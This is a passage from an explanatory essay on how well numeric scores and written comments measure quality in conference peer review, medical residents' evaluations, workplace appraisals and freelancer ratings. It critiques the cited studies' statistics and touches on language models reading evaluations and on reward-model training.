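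If single low scores do act as vetoes, that is a reason to read the comments. Suppose three reviewers admire the drug trial from the earlier example and a fourth notices that it counts forty patients twice. The chair can see from the fourth reviewer's score of 3 that someone objects, but has to read the comment to learn that the objection is fatal and that the other three reviewers missed it.

### Review scores and later citations

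A fairer test needs a measure of quality that the scores did not help to produce. Researchers usually use citations, which review scores predict poorly. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs et al., 2025) correlated average scores with the logarithm of monthly citations for accepted papers with at least one citation. The correlation was 0.15 across 4,920 ICLR papers, which means that scores account for about 2% of the variation in log citations. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, the correlation was about 0.09 to 0.10. *ReviewGuard* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.18 for the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers in its data.

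The most detailed study is a follow-up to an experiment at NeurIPS in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, had chaired the conference's programme that year and sent 166 papers through two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of them, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. To find out why, Cortes and Lawrence split every score at the conference into three parts:

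$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$, $f_i$ is the quality on which reviewers agree, $b_j$ is the reviewer's general generosity, and $\epsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The variances of $f_i$, $b_j$ and $\epsilon_{ij}$ were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Personal opinion makes up about half of the variation that remains after the model removes generosity.

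Even that may be too favourable to the scores. If a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.5, the averaging formula from the NIH studies predicts a correlation of 0.75 between two committees of three. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for a single reviewer, close to the 0.34 in the NIH data. Cortes and Lawrence compare the 0.55 with a predicted 0.50, but that prediction is for single reviewers. NeurIPS reviewers discuss papers before the decision, and as in the NIH panels, discussion may have created agreement within each committee but not between committees.

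Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citation counts. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. For the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The NIH data suggest the same.

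Selection probably explains part of the difference, as it did for the funded NIH applications. The few accepted papers with lower scores presumably got in because a chair saw some other merit in them, and that merit may have led to citations later.

Two other answers on the NeurIPS review form correlated more strongly with citations than the overall score did. The correlation was 0.16 for a yes-or-no question about potential impact and 0.25 for the reviewer's stated confidence in the review. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers are also more likely to cite.

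Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, compared review scores at ICML, a third machine-learning conference, with authors' rankings of their own submissions. Among 280 authors with more than one accepted paper, the papers they ranked highest received 27.4 citations on average and those they ranked lowest received 13.8. Grouping the same authors' papers by final review score gave a smaller gap, 25.6 against 17.6, which was not statistically significant.

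One paper with 979 citations distorts this comparison. Its authors ranked it first among their submissions, but reviewers scored it below the others. If it counts once among the 280 authors, removing it would shrink the gap for authors' rankings from 13.5 to about 10 and widen the gap for review scores from 7.9 to about 11. The study shows that reviewers underrated one highly cited paper, but it doesn't show that their scores were generally worse than authors' rankings.

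### Comments under two standards

Of these studies, only *Assisting Decision Making in Scholarly Peer Review* (Dycke, Simpson and colleagues, 2021) tested comments and scores against both decisions and citations. It used reviews of 1,538 submissions to ACL 2018, a computational-linguistics conference. The researchers converted each reviewer's scores into preferences, so a 5 for one paper and a 3 for another became a preference for the first. They then trained a model on these preferences to estimate each paper's quality, much as engineers train a reward model. One version of the model received several statistics about each paper's scores, another a numerical representation of its reviews' text, and a third both.

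| Ranking method | Chance of ranking an accepted paper above a rejected one | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, weighted by confidence | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Model with scores | 0.90 | 0.13 |
| Model with text | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Model with both | 0.89 | 0.20 |

The scores predict decisions better than the text does, but the text is the better predictor of citations. We would expect this if the scores did well in Wen's study partly because they influenced the chairs.

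However, the advantage for text is uncertain. Citation counts were available only for accepted papers, so the test covered only about 300 papers. A correlation from a sample that size has a standard error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.10 could be partly due to chance. The text model was also trained on preferences derived from the scores, so its results don't reflect the comments alone.

It also isn't clear that the model relied on what reviewers thought of the papers. Dycke and colleagues found that the review features that best tracked citations were the summary of the paper and its contributions, together with counts of sentence types such as requests and evaluations. A summary describes what a paper does, so the model may have learned which kinds of contribution reviewers tend to prefer, and those kinds may also attract citations. Adjusting the citation counts for each of the conference's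 tracks made almost no difference, but each track covers many topics, so the adjustment doesn't rule out this explanation.

Citations are a poor measure of quality because they measure attention from other researchers and do not show whether a paper's results are correct. A trial that counted its patients twice could collect hundreds of citations before anyone noticed, and more from papers pointing out the mistake. Cortes and Lawrence add that citations miss a paper's use in industry, public policy and education, and Hoepner and colleagues note that famous authors and fashionable fields attract more of them. An overall score also does not have to predict citations. The NeurIPS form had a separate question about impact because a sound paper may have little influence. The weak correlations and the ACL result are therefore only mild evidence for trusting comments over scores.

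### The same score in different research areas

Acceptance rates also differ between fields for papers with the same average score. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026 into 219 topics. Among papers with an average score of about 5.0, the five topics with the highest acceptance rates averaged 52.6% and the five with the lowest averaged 6.6%.

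That eightfold ratio is the largest Xu and colleagues found, and it combines six years in which standards changed. In the 14 broad areas with three years of data, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by between 0.33 and 1.09 points. A topic with most of its papers in recent years would therefore look unusually successful at a score of 5.0. Within 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics at that score was 6.2 percentage points. Chance could produce much of this gap. If each topic had 75 papers at that score and a true acceptance rate of 30%, random variation would give a median gap of about 5 points. But when Xu and colleagues tested all the topics together, allowing for score and year, topic improved the prediction of acceptance (p = 0.018). The effect seems real but modest for most topics.

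ICLR may still be treating equally good papers equally. Reviewers in one area may be stricter, so that their 5 is worth another area's 6, and chairs may correct for that. Chairs may also respond to something in the comments that the scores leave out. Either way, the score is incomplete. Xu and colleagues note that one reviewer may give a 6 to sound but unexciting work and another may give a 6 to a brilliant idea with poor execution, and both scores count the same in the average. They want chairs to engage with the written reviews in borderline cases and record which claims decided the outcome. Engineers who pool scores from several fields to train a reward model face a similar problem, because the model could learn each field's scoring habits along with its judgments of quality.

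### Consistency, confidence and hedging

A reviewer whose comments don't fit the score may be less trustworthy in other ways. Chakraborty and colleagues counted scores of 6 and above as votes to accept, then split roughly 8,000 ICLR reviews by whether the vote matched the chair's decision. About a quarter didn't match. In those reviews, the sentiment of the comments correlated less closely with the reviewer's own vote, and the reviewers were less confident, averaging 3.67 out of 5 compared with 3.88 for the rest.

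This is a correlation across groups of reviews, and borderline scores could produce it without any inconsistency. A reviewer who gives a 5 or a 6 will often write mixed comments and disagree with the chair's decision, even if the score matches the comments. Researchers would need to compare reviews with the same score to separate the two explanations. The chair's decision also depends on the scores, so agreement with it is not independent evidence that a review is good.

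Reviewers' confidence ratings can also be compared with their comments, since an unsure reviewer might hedge. Wu, Xi and Zhang (2025), in *Are the confidence scores of reviewers consistent with the review content?*, examined about 34,000 reviews, mostly from ICLR, and concluded that confidence and text are highly consistent. Review length fits that conclusion, as the least confident reviewers wrote 239 words on average and the most confident wrote 511.

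The most confident reviewers wrote about five hedged sentences per review, compared with two for the least confident. Longer reviews contain more hedged sentences, but the proportion doesn't fall with confidence either. It is about 17% at the lowest confidence level and 19% at the highest, based on the rounded averages that Wu and colleagues publish.

Reviewers may hedge out of politeness rather than doubt. A reviewer who is certain that the experiments are unconvincing might still write that they "could perhaps be more convincing." Consistent with this, 71% of the opinions in the most confident reviewers' hedged sentences were negative, compared with 61% for the least confident. A program that inferred confidence from words such as "could" and "perhaps" would therefore mistake some firm criticism for uncertainty, making it a poor substitute for the reviewer's own confidence rating. At NeurIPS,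 that rating predicted citations better than the overall score did.

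## Supervisors' reports on trainee doctors

Unlike a conference reviewer, who judges a document, a senior doctor evaluating a trainee judges someone they have worked beside for weeks. Doctors training in a specialty, known in North America as residents, rotate through hospital departments, and a supervisor fills in a report on them at the end of each rotation. The University of Toronto's form for internal medicine has 18 items to score from 1 to 5, an overall score, and one box for comments on strengths and areas that need improvement. The reports help the programme director decide who moves up and who needs extra training, and are also supposed to help residents improve.

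Many supervisors hesitate to put a bad opinion on record. Medical educators call it "failure to fail" when a supervisor passes a trainee whose work isn't good enough. *An Analysis of Written and Numeric Scores in End-of-Rotation Forms* (Anderson, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) lists guilt, concern for the resident's future and institutional culture among the reasons.

### The unused end of the scale

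Anderson and colleagues collected 4,869 reports on 58 residents at three US programmes. Of the 77,434 scores on individual items, 691 (0.89%) were below the expected level. In the internal medicine programme, 39 of 33,569 were. About 70% of that programme's scores were "at level" and 30% were "above level", so its supervisors almost always used the top two points of the three-point scale.

Low scores should be rare among competent residents, and the data exclude anyone who didn't finish training. An older study of a surgical programme, which Anderson and colleagues cite, is better evidence of leniency. In that study, 18% of residents who needed remediation (extra help to correct a deficiency) had never received a score below "very good".

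Criticism was more common in the comments, appearing in 14.6% of the 3,767. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a supervisor can suggest an improvement to a resident who is doing fine. The researchers judged 71% of the comments irrelevant, often because they were just lists of adjectives, and only 6.5% both criticised something and gave useful detail.

### Ranking residents from comments alone

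Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and Eva (2017), in *The Hidden Value of Narrative Comments for Assessment*, tested whether readers agree about what such vague comments imply, using comments on 94 first-year residents from two cohorts at Toronto. They gave the comments, without the scores, to 24 internal medicine specialists from outside the programme. Each specialist read a year's comments on 15 or 16 residents from one cohort, sorted the residents into four categories from outstanding to unsafe, and then ranked them within each category, which took about 45 minutes. The specialists then repeated the task for 15 or 16 residents from the other cohort, using only the first three reports of the year. Nearly every resident had four readers for each task.

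The study measures reliability with a generalizability coefficient, $G$, which is the share of the variance in rank that comes from differences between residents. The reliability of NIH scores is also a share of variance. Suppose the variance between residents is 60 and the variance among readers of the same resident's comments is 40. With one reader, $G$ is 0.60. Averaging four readers cuts the variance among readers to 10, which raises $G$ to 60/70, or about 0.86.

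With a full year of comments, $G$ in the two cohorts was 0.60 and 0.73 for one reader, and 0.85 and 0.91 for four readers. With only the first three reports, it was 0.66 and 0.60 for one reader, and 0.80 and 0.75 for two. Ginsburg and colleagues suggest that two doctors reading the comments early in the year could identify residents who need help.

These figures are much higher than the reliability of grant or conference scores, but they measure something different. NIH reviewers each formed their own opinion of the same application. In Toronto's study, supervisors had already formed the opinions, so $G$ measures only how consistently readers interpreted their comments. Scores would get 1.0 on the same test, because four people who average the same numbers get the same ranking. It also makes sense that a single reader's $G$ was about as high with three reports as with a full year, since the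 extra reports add information about the resident but don't necessarily make readers interpret the text more consistently.

Agreement among the readers also doesn't show that they are right. If a supervisor writes "solid" as a compliment and all four readers take it as a criticism, they will agree and be wrong. They will also agree, and be wrong about the resident, if the supervisor has clearly praised someone charming but incompetent.

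A 2013 study by Ginsburg, Eva and Regehr, summarised in Sherbino's *Assessment Literature (from the last 12 months) that every CE should read*, measured how far different supervisors agreed about the same resident, using 903 reports on 63 residents. The scores had a reliability of about 0.5 over nine rotations. By the averaging formula from the NIH studies, that implies about 0.1 for a single report, close to the 0.08 for a single grant reviewer.

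Even so, scores from the first two years correlated at about 0.4 with third-year scores, and at about 0.6 with a ranking of the third-year residents. Bunched scores can therefore still put residents in a useful order if there are enough scores. The comments did not improve the predictions. They may have contained much the same information as the scores, since the same supervisors gave both.

The 2017 study also shows no clear advantage for comments. Rankings based on the first three reports correlated with rankings based on the full year's reports at 0.66 and 0.63 for comments, and at 0.76 and 0.63 for scores. All four correlations are inflated because the full year's reports include the first three.

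### Warnings in the first six months

Comments might still reveal a problem before the scores do. In *Warnings in early narrative assessment that might predict performance in residency*, Kelleher, Kinnear and colleagues (2021) chose 26 residents at the University of Cincinnati whose scores over three years were well below what a statistical model predicted, and 13 others for comparison. They analysed what assessors had written about all 39 during the residents' first six months.

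Assessors gave both groups plenty of criticism, telling residents in each to read more, work faster and gain confidence. Comments about the lower-scoring group more often mentioned missed details, poor communication with patients and difficulty seeing the overall picture. Assessors also worded their criticism of this group differently, describing faults as deficiencies instead of opportunities to improve, comparing the resident unfavourably with peers, or warning of danger to patients. One wrote that senior colleagues "need to keep close eye on them, look at everything".

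These patterns are plausible, but the study didn't test whether they predict anything. Kelleher and colleagues found them by comparing groups whose results they already had, and did not try them on new residents. The three-year average also includes scores from the first six months, when the same assessors were writing the comments, so an early warning in the comments may only reflect an early low score.

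Kelleher and colleagues also cite two attempts to use negative comments as a warning. In one, an algorithm flagged residents by searching for keywords, and only 23% of those flagged went on to struggle. That is still roughly two to five times the average rate if, as estimates suggest, 5–10% of residents struggle. In the other, 12 of 17 residents in good standing had received negative comments. A worrying comment is therefore a good reason to look more closely at a resident, but not to penalise one.

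Evaluators tend to give higher scores when their comments contain more praise. Among 33 residents evaluated over three years at the University of Illinois at Chicago, the relationship had a coefficient of 0.46, which can be read like a correlation. On a seven-point scale where 7 means "ready for unsupervised practice", the average score rose only from 5.31 in the first year to 5.86 in the third. The comments changed more noticeably, as evaluators wrote less about medical knowledge and more about leadership and teaching. Evaluators probably compared residents with others at the same stage, so a 5.5 meant a different level of ability each year.

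### When "good" means bad

Doctors often express doubts about a resident through faint praise. For *Reading between the lines*, Ginsburg, Regehr and colleagues (2015) interviewed 24 supervisors who had just ranked residents using written comments about them. The supervisors said they read the comments for signals instead of taking them at face value.

| What the supervisor wrote | How experienced readers took it |
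|---|---|
| "Good", "solid" or "meets expectations" | Borderline or below average |
| "Improving", "developing" or "evolving" | Still has a weakness |
| Praise for hard work, with nothing about knowledge | Knowledge may be poor |
| "Exemplary" or "chief resident material" | Outstanding |

Letters from medical schools follow similar conventions. Ginsburg and colleagues cite one study that found that "good" was code for below average. In another study, no school used "excellent" for its top category of students, and at more than half of the schools an "excellent" student could be in the bottom half of the class. German employers use a comparable code in job references.

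Ginsburg and colleagues explain the code as politeness. A supervisor can spare the resident's feelings and still warn the programme director, if the director knows what the words mean. Residents seem to understand the code too. In *Cracking the code*, Ginsburg, van der Vleuten and colleagues had 12 second-year residents rank 48 first-year residents from an earlier year, using their supervisors' written comments. The reliability with four readers was 0.84, and the residents' rankings correlated at 0.90 with those of senior doctors.

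The code works less well when a reader doesn't know the writer. Some supervisors use superlatives freely and others almost never do, and readers in the 2015 study found it frustrating not to know whose comments they were reading. Some writers may not know the code exists. In *Moving Beyond "Outstanding"*, neurology programme directors worried that such writers might harm a student by accident, and one said that "the word good is one of the worst things that you can say".

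Supervisors are supposed to record residents' progress, but the readers took words such as "improving" as a sign of weakness. A resident who responds well to criticism may therefore look worse in written comments than one whose supervisor never mentioned the problem.

### What a literal reader would miss

A reader who takes supervisors' comments literally will infer scores that are too high, and can both flag false mismatches and miss real ones. Suppose a supervisor calls a resident "solid" and gives a 3 out of 5. Someone who knows that "solid" signals reservations sees that the comment fits the score, but a literal reader sees praise with a mediocre score and flags a mismatch. If the score is 5, the literal reader finds nothing wrong and misses the supervisor's reservations.

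Older software had this difficulty. In *Comparing Machine Learning Models and Human Raters*, Kibble and Plochocki ran three commercial sentiment tools on evaluations of 30 medical students from all four of their school's class ranks, the lowest of which is called "good". The tools classified all 30 evaluations as positive. Their rankings of the students did not correlate significantly with one another or with the rankings of two faculty members, which correlated with each other at 0.76.

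Language models do better. Partin, Dambro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Agreement Between ChatGPT and the Clinical Competency Committee*, gave GPT-4o mini the written feedback on 24 family medicine residents and had it rate each resident from 1 to 5 on 11 skills. Overall, its ratings correlated at 0.82 with those of the committee that officially assesses residents, but the correlation was only 0.36 among the nine first-year residents. On average, the model rated first-year residents 1.15 levels higher than the committee did, second-year residents 0.45 levels higher, and third-year residents almost exactly the same.

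The model's errors probably came from not knowing what standard the supervisors had in mind. The prompt did not give the resident's year, and "excellent" may mean excellent for a beginner. If the model had instead missed the politeness code, it would probably have overrated residents in every year. The samples are tiny, and newer models are far more capable. They may well know that "good" can be faint praise, since medical journals have discussed it for years. But unless the pipeline supplies the information, even a very capable model can't know the resident's year or whether a particular supervisor calls everyone outstanding.

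### Replacing scores with descriptions

Some educators would stop asking supervisors for scores. Hanson, Rosenberg and Lane (2013) argue in *Narrative descriptions should replace grades and numerical ratings for clinical performance* that supervisors' judgments get lost in the conversion to numbers. To score a resident, a supervisor has to remember what the resident did, match it to a list of abstract skills, form an overall picture and turn that into a number. Two supervisors can see the same thing and score it differently, as the NIH reviewers seem to have done with weaknesses in grant applications.

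Under their proposal, supervisors would describe what they saw residents do. A small group of faculty would then sort the descriptions by skill and place each resident on a scale of milestones, which are defined stages of progress. This would still produce something like a score, but the group would assign it by a common standard after reading descriptions from many supervisors. An AI pipeline works in much the same way when it collects critiques and has a separate model turn them into rewards.

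The proposal depends on supervisors writing down what they think. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that many avoid negative comments and that some will tell a director things they refuse to put in writing. If most comments are as vague as the ones Anderson and colleagues examined, the faculty group would have little information to use. Dropping scores would also discard data that helped predict later performance in the 2013 study. It would be safer to keep the scores and have the faculty group assign its levels before seeing them, then investigate any large differences between the two.

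### Gender, race and ethnicity

Another objection is that supervisors may be biased and describe equally good residents differently. Brewer, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Gender and Inconsistent Evaluations*, studied 11,845 evaluations of 202 emergency medicine residents at four US programmes. They counted each resident's positive, mixed and negative comments and correlated the counts with the resident's average score.

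| Type of comment | Correlation with score, men | Correlation with score, women |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Mixed | −0.39 | −0.13 |
| Negative | −0.46 | −0.22 |

Brewer and colleagues conclude that women receive less consistent evaluations. The correlations fit that conclusion, but the study included only 67 women, and none of the three differences is statistically significant by the usual test for comparing two correlations. The differences for mixed and negative comments come close (p ≈ 0.07). Brewer and colleagues also report that about 11% more women than men received inconsistent feedback overall. The counts are 26 of 67 women (39%) and 42 of 135 men (31%), and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

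Some of the apparent inconsistencies may not be real. One supervisor wrote that a first-year resident "seemed to have reasonable skills for her level" and gave her a 1 out of 5. Brewer and colleagues treat this as praise with a failing score, but they also describe 1 on the scale as the level expected of an incoming resident, so the score may fit the comment. Readers who know how supervisors soften criticism would also take "reasonable" as faint praise.

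Klein, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of narrative assessments of internal medicine resident performance*, offer stronger evidence from 3,383 evaluations of 698 residents at six programmes. After adjusting for scores and other factors, they found that comments about women were more positive than comments about men, but only by 0.06 points on a seven-point scale (p = 0.045). Inferring scores from tone would therefore shift ratings very slightly in women's favour. This comparison can't show whether the original scores were themselves biased.

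Klein and colleagues found no difference by race or ethnicity in how positive or specific the comments were. Only 447 of the evaluations concerned residents from groups underrepresented in medicine, so they could have missed a small difference. They also did not compare which qualities supervisors praised.

The clearest gender difference was that women's odds of receiving a highly specific comment were 29% lower than men's. This could matter more than the difference in tone, because the experienced readers in the 2015 study trusted specific comments more and were suspicious of generic ones. Such readers might discount the praise women receive, even though it is slightly warmer.

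## Annual appraisals in companies

In most large companies, managers score their employees once a year and add written comments. Like the hospital supervisors, managers may not want to hurt someone they work with every day. They also know that the score can affect that person's pay. *What Do Performance Appraisals Do?* (Cappelli and Conyon, 2016) found that scores at one US firm were related to raises, bonuses, promotions, demotions and dismissals. Comments sometimes have no formal role in those decisions, so appraisals can show whether people are more honest in their comments than in their scores when only the scores have consequences.

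### Why managers inflate ratings

Managers rarely use the bottom of the rating scale. *Subjective Performance Evaluations and Employee Careers*, by Frederiksen, Lange and Kriechel, examined personnel records from six large companies in the US and Europe, nearly all of which used a five- or six-point scale. Typically, more than 95% of the ratings fell on three values at the upper end.

The National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), a review for US policymakers, explains why managers inflate ratings. A low rating costs the employee money and leaves the manager with a resentful, less motivated subordinate, while a high rating avoids this. Managers may also increase a score to make up for a poor raise the year before. In one set of Navy interviews, most raters said they considered the consequences before filling in the form, then chose the rating most likely to get the result they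 wanted. The review cites seven studies in which ratings for pay or promotion were more lenient than ratings for research or feedback, and three that found no such effect.

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of pay on ratings. Online workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Each supervisor saw a worker's result for one page and gave a rating from 0 to 100, which was supposed to reflect the percentage correct on all ten. Some supervisors, chosen at random, learned that the rating would set the worker's bonus. For the same result, they gave ratings 9.7 points higher than the other supervisors did, even though the bonus was only two cents per point and the difference came to about 19 cents.

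The supervisors were about equally generous to good and bad workers, so their generosity distorted the ranking little. Similarly, the expert who adds two points to all four drug-trial analyses leaves the advantages unchanged. On a five-point scale, however, if a manager adds a point to everyone, the employees who deserved a 4 and a 5 both get a 5.

A supervisor's high ratings may reflect good management as well as leniency. Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), in *Supervisors and Performance Management Systems*, studied a Scandinavian service company with about 13,000 workers. Supervisors there differed widely in how they rated similar employees, but the teams of high-rating supervisors also did better on objective measures. They conclude that much of the difference in ratings comes from better management. If so, subtracting each manager's average rating to correct for leniency would also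 remove some real differences in performance. Their result only concerns differences between supervisors, so all of them could still be too generous.

### What comments add to ratings

If pay inflates the scores, comments that don't affect pay should be more candid. In *Quantifying with words* (2018), Speer tested how useful such comments are, using data from a large US financial company. He used one large set of appraisal comments to develop a way to score sentiment, then applied it to a separate set of appraisals covering two years.

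Speer, Perrotta and Kordsmeyer (2024), in *Taking It Easy*, describe the usual procedure for this kind of scoring. A program removes uninformative words, counts the remaining words and phrases in each comment, and learns from examples how much each one should raise or lower the score. In its simplest form, the text-implied score is

$$\hat t = w_0+\sum_k w_k x_k,$$

where $x_k$ is the number of times phrase $k$ appears, $w_k$ is the weight the program has learned for it, and $w_0$ is a starting value. Unlike a fixed list of positive and negative words, this method can learn that a mild compliment is a bad sign in a particular company, provided the examples show it.

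Speer found that the text-implied scores were reliable from one year to the next and agreed to some extent with the managers' ratings. The scores and ratings together also predicted later ratings, dismissals, promotions and pay increases better than the ratings alone.

That doesn't make the comments better than the ratings, because almost any second measurement of the same thing helps if its errors are partly independent. Suppose ratings and comments each have a correlation of $r$ with some later outcome and a correlation of $c$ with each other. Together they explain this share of the variation in the outcome:

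$$R^2=\frac{2r^2}{1+c}$$

If $r$ is 0.30, an invented figure, the ratings alone explain 9% of the variance. Human readers later found a $c$ of 0.54 in a sample of this company's comments, and at that value adding the comments would raise the share to 11.7%. Adding a rating from a second, equally good manager instead would raise it to 10.9%, assuming the two managers' ratings correlate at about 0.65, the best estimate that Speer and colleagues cite.

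Speer expected comments to help because they add information and may be less distorted by managers' motives. He limited the second reason to settings where comments are not explicitly tied to administrative outcomes such as pay. That condition matters when comments are used in place of scores. If a company set raises using scores inferred from comments, managers would have the same reason to inflate their comments that they now have to inflate their ratings.

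The outcomes are also a weak test of validity because managers decide several of them. A manager who overrates a likeable employee may write a glowing comment this year and recommend a promotion next year. The comment would then predict the promotion without being reliable evidence about the employee's work.

As with ICLR decisions, though, this circularity probably favours the scores, since the company used its ratings in administrative decisions. It is therefore somewhat impressive that the comments added anything. The most likely explanation is that managers reveal more of what they really think in their comments. Comments would then help when a manager knows an employee is struggling and scores them kindly anyway, but not when the manager is wrong about the employee.

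Comments can also change the performance they seem to predict. David (2013), in *Examining the Role of Narrative Performance Appraisal Comments on Performance*, coded the comments on 1,019 nurses and found that more favourable comments went with better performance a year later. David theorises that encouraging feedback motivates people. If so, some of the nurses improved because of the praise, and the correlation overstates how accurately the comments described them at the time.

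### When pay is at stake

Data from the 2024 study allow a rough check on whether comments and ratings diverge when the ratings have consequences. Speer and colleagues assembled six sets of appraisals and scored 1,043 of the comments from 1 to 5, with two of the three researchers reading each one. The table shows how closely their scores for the comments matched the original ratings.

| Who rated whom | Purpose | Correlation of comments with ratings |
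|---|---|---|
| Managers recruited online, rating subordinates | Research | 0.76 |
| Students with jobs, rating their bosses in several comments | Research | 0.77 |
| Students with jobs, rating their bosses in one comment | Research | 0.75 |
| Managers at a US financial company | Real annual review | 0.54 |
| Managers at a European wholesale company | Real annual review | 0.43 |
| Managers recruited online, rating subordinates | Imagined annual review affecting pay | 0.36 |

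The correlation was at least 0.75 in every set collected purely for research and at most 0.54 in every set with real or imagined consequences. Speer and colleagues note that administrative use makes bias more likely in the two companies' data. The gap remains after correcting for the readers' inconsistency, with correlations of about 0.78 to 0.82 for the research sets and 0.38 to 0.59 for the others.

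This is suggestive, but nobody assigned the purpose at random, and the sets differ in other ways. Two of the research sets asked for comments and ratings on several aspects of the job, which makes both more reliable. The companies' comments were harder to interpret because some managers used internal jargon, listed sales figures or gave advice instead of a judgment. The set in which students wrote a single comment is the best evidence against these explanations, but it has only 133 appraisals. A low correlation also can't show whether the ratings or the comments became less accurate.

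### Language models as readers of appraisals

A company with thousands of appraisals needs software to read them. Speer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, to score each comment from 1 to 5 without training them for the task. They also trained a smaller language model to do it. GPT-4's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the human readers' scores, and the trained model's scores reached 0.87.

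Speer and colleagues compare these figures with the reliability of a single human reader, 0.79, and conclude that the models did better. The comparison flatters the models, because their scores were checked against the average of two readers, and an average contains less noise than one person's score. If a third, equally reliable person had read the comments, that person's expected correlation with the average would have been

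$$\frac{0.79}{\sqrt{(1+0.79)/2}}\approx 0.84.$$

GPT-4 therefore read appraisals about as well as another human reader. A model that used the older method of counting words, trained on the managers' ratings, had a correlation of 0.59 with the human readers, compared with 0.79 for a language model with the same training. Speer's 2018 study used the older method, so it may have understated how much information the comments contained.

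At the US financial company, a model trained on ratings also picked up clues in the comments that GPT-4 missed. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with the managers' ratings, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4's scores from the same comments. Managers there may have had their own conventions, like the doctors who use "good" to mean below average.

Training a model to predict ratings from comments can hide leniency, though. If managers routinely give a 4 to people they describe in lukewarm terms, the model will learn that lukewarm terms mean a 4. It will then predict the ratings well but fail to flag the mismatch that was evidence of leniency. A model trained on independent human readings of the comments avoids this problem but may miss the company's conventions.

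Results can also change with the instructions. When Speer and colleagues asked for scores from 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 5, the correlation with human readers fell by 12% and the correlation with ratings fell by 16%. They recommend checking the scores against human readers again whenever the model, the prompt or the kind of comment changes substantially.

Companies could instead have a model rate employees directly. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information as the supervisors in the typing experiment. Its ratings were closer to the workers' true performance, and they didn't rise when the prompt mentioned the bonus. But the model was lenient when it had no objective standard. Rilke and Sliwka told it to give a 1 to the worst fifth of chief executives at 500 large US companies, but it gave a 1 to only 0.2% of the executives. They suggest that it learned this leniency from the human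 writing in its training data. The model gave only numbers, so we can't tell whether its written comments would have been more candid.

### Dropping the number

Several well-known companies have abolished ratings and kept only the written evaluation, and many employees may approve. In experiments with about 1,600 US workers, Zitek and colleagues found that people generally thought feedback without a number was fairest. Formats with a number seemed fairer when the feedback was extremely positive, and the advantage of words alone doesn't extend to decisions about pay. Employees' sense of fairness is also a poor guide to accuracy, since they may prefer comments for being gentler or easier to interpret favourably.

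An experiment by Stubbs, in *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, suggests that dropping the numerical rating can make written comments less honest. Stubbs gave supervisors a reason to evaluate an employee more or less favourably than they otherwise would. Some supervisors wrote only comments, and others also had to give a rating. The comments reflected the supervisors' incentives in both groups, but less so in the group that also gave ratings.

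Stubbs's explanation is that numerical ratings tend to drift towards the middle of the scale, which limits how far supervisors will push them in either direction. Stubbs adds that supervisors want their words and numbers to be consistent, so they moderate their comments when the rating is moderate. An earlier conference version, *Narrative Feedback in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, likewise reports that supervisors' motives appeared to affect the ratings less than the narratives.

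For example, a supervisor who wants to help a friend might write comments that read like a 5 when the work deserves a 2. If asked for a score as well, the supervisor might give a 3 and tone down the praise to match. But giving a cautious 4 could also lead an honest supervisor to praise an outstanding employee less than the employee deserves. Requiring a score may therefore reduce bias but also remove some accurate information from the comments.

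The protection also depends on the rating being less distorted than the comments. Stubbs's explanation relies on ratings drifting to the middle, but the ratings in the six companies' records were bunched near the top. A manager who has inflated a rating to secure someone's raise might inflate the comments too, to be consistent. Speer's and Stubbs's results are compatible if evaluators distort whichever signal serves their purpose. Comments may be more candid when only the rating determines pay, but a company that drops the rating will probably have to base pay on the comments.

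Leniency is also harder to detect when managers adjust their comments to fit an inflated rating, because doing so removes the mismatch that might have exposed it. Agreement between one manager's comments and rating is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between independent evaluators.

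## Freelancer ratings and German job references

Managers' comments may be more candid than their ratings because comments are in words, or because nobody's pay depends on them. Two cases help separate these explanations. On a large freelancing site, clients gave freelancers a private score, which other clients couldn't see until the site began to publish it. In Germany, employees who leave a job can demand a written reference, which has no numerical score but can affect whether they get their next job.

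### Rising scores on a freelancing site

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies an online labour market where clients hire freelancers for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry. When a contract ends, the client writes comments and gives one to five stars on six aspects of the work, which the site combines into one score. Freelancers rate clients too. The site hides each side's feedback until both have submitted theirs or 14 days have passed, so neither can retaliate against a low score by giving one in return.

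The average score for freelancers rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of contracts with a perfect 5 rose from 33% to 85%. Average scores also rose in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on, including a home-sharing site.

Clients may have become more satisfied, since freelancers gain experience, weak ones leave and the site gets better at matching people. Or they may have started giving higher scores without being any more satisfied, which Filippas and colleagues call reputation inflation. The rise in scores was similar for first-time and experienced clients, for cheap and expensive jobs, and for the most common kinds of work. A change in the mix of clients or jobs therefore can't explain it, but a general improvement in the work still could.

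### Using comments to measure inflation

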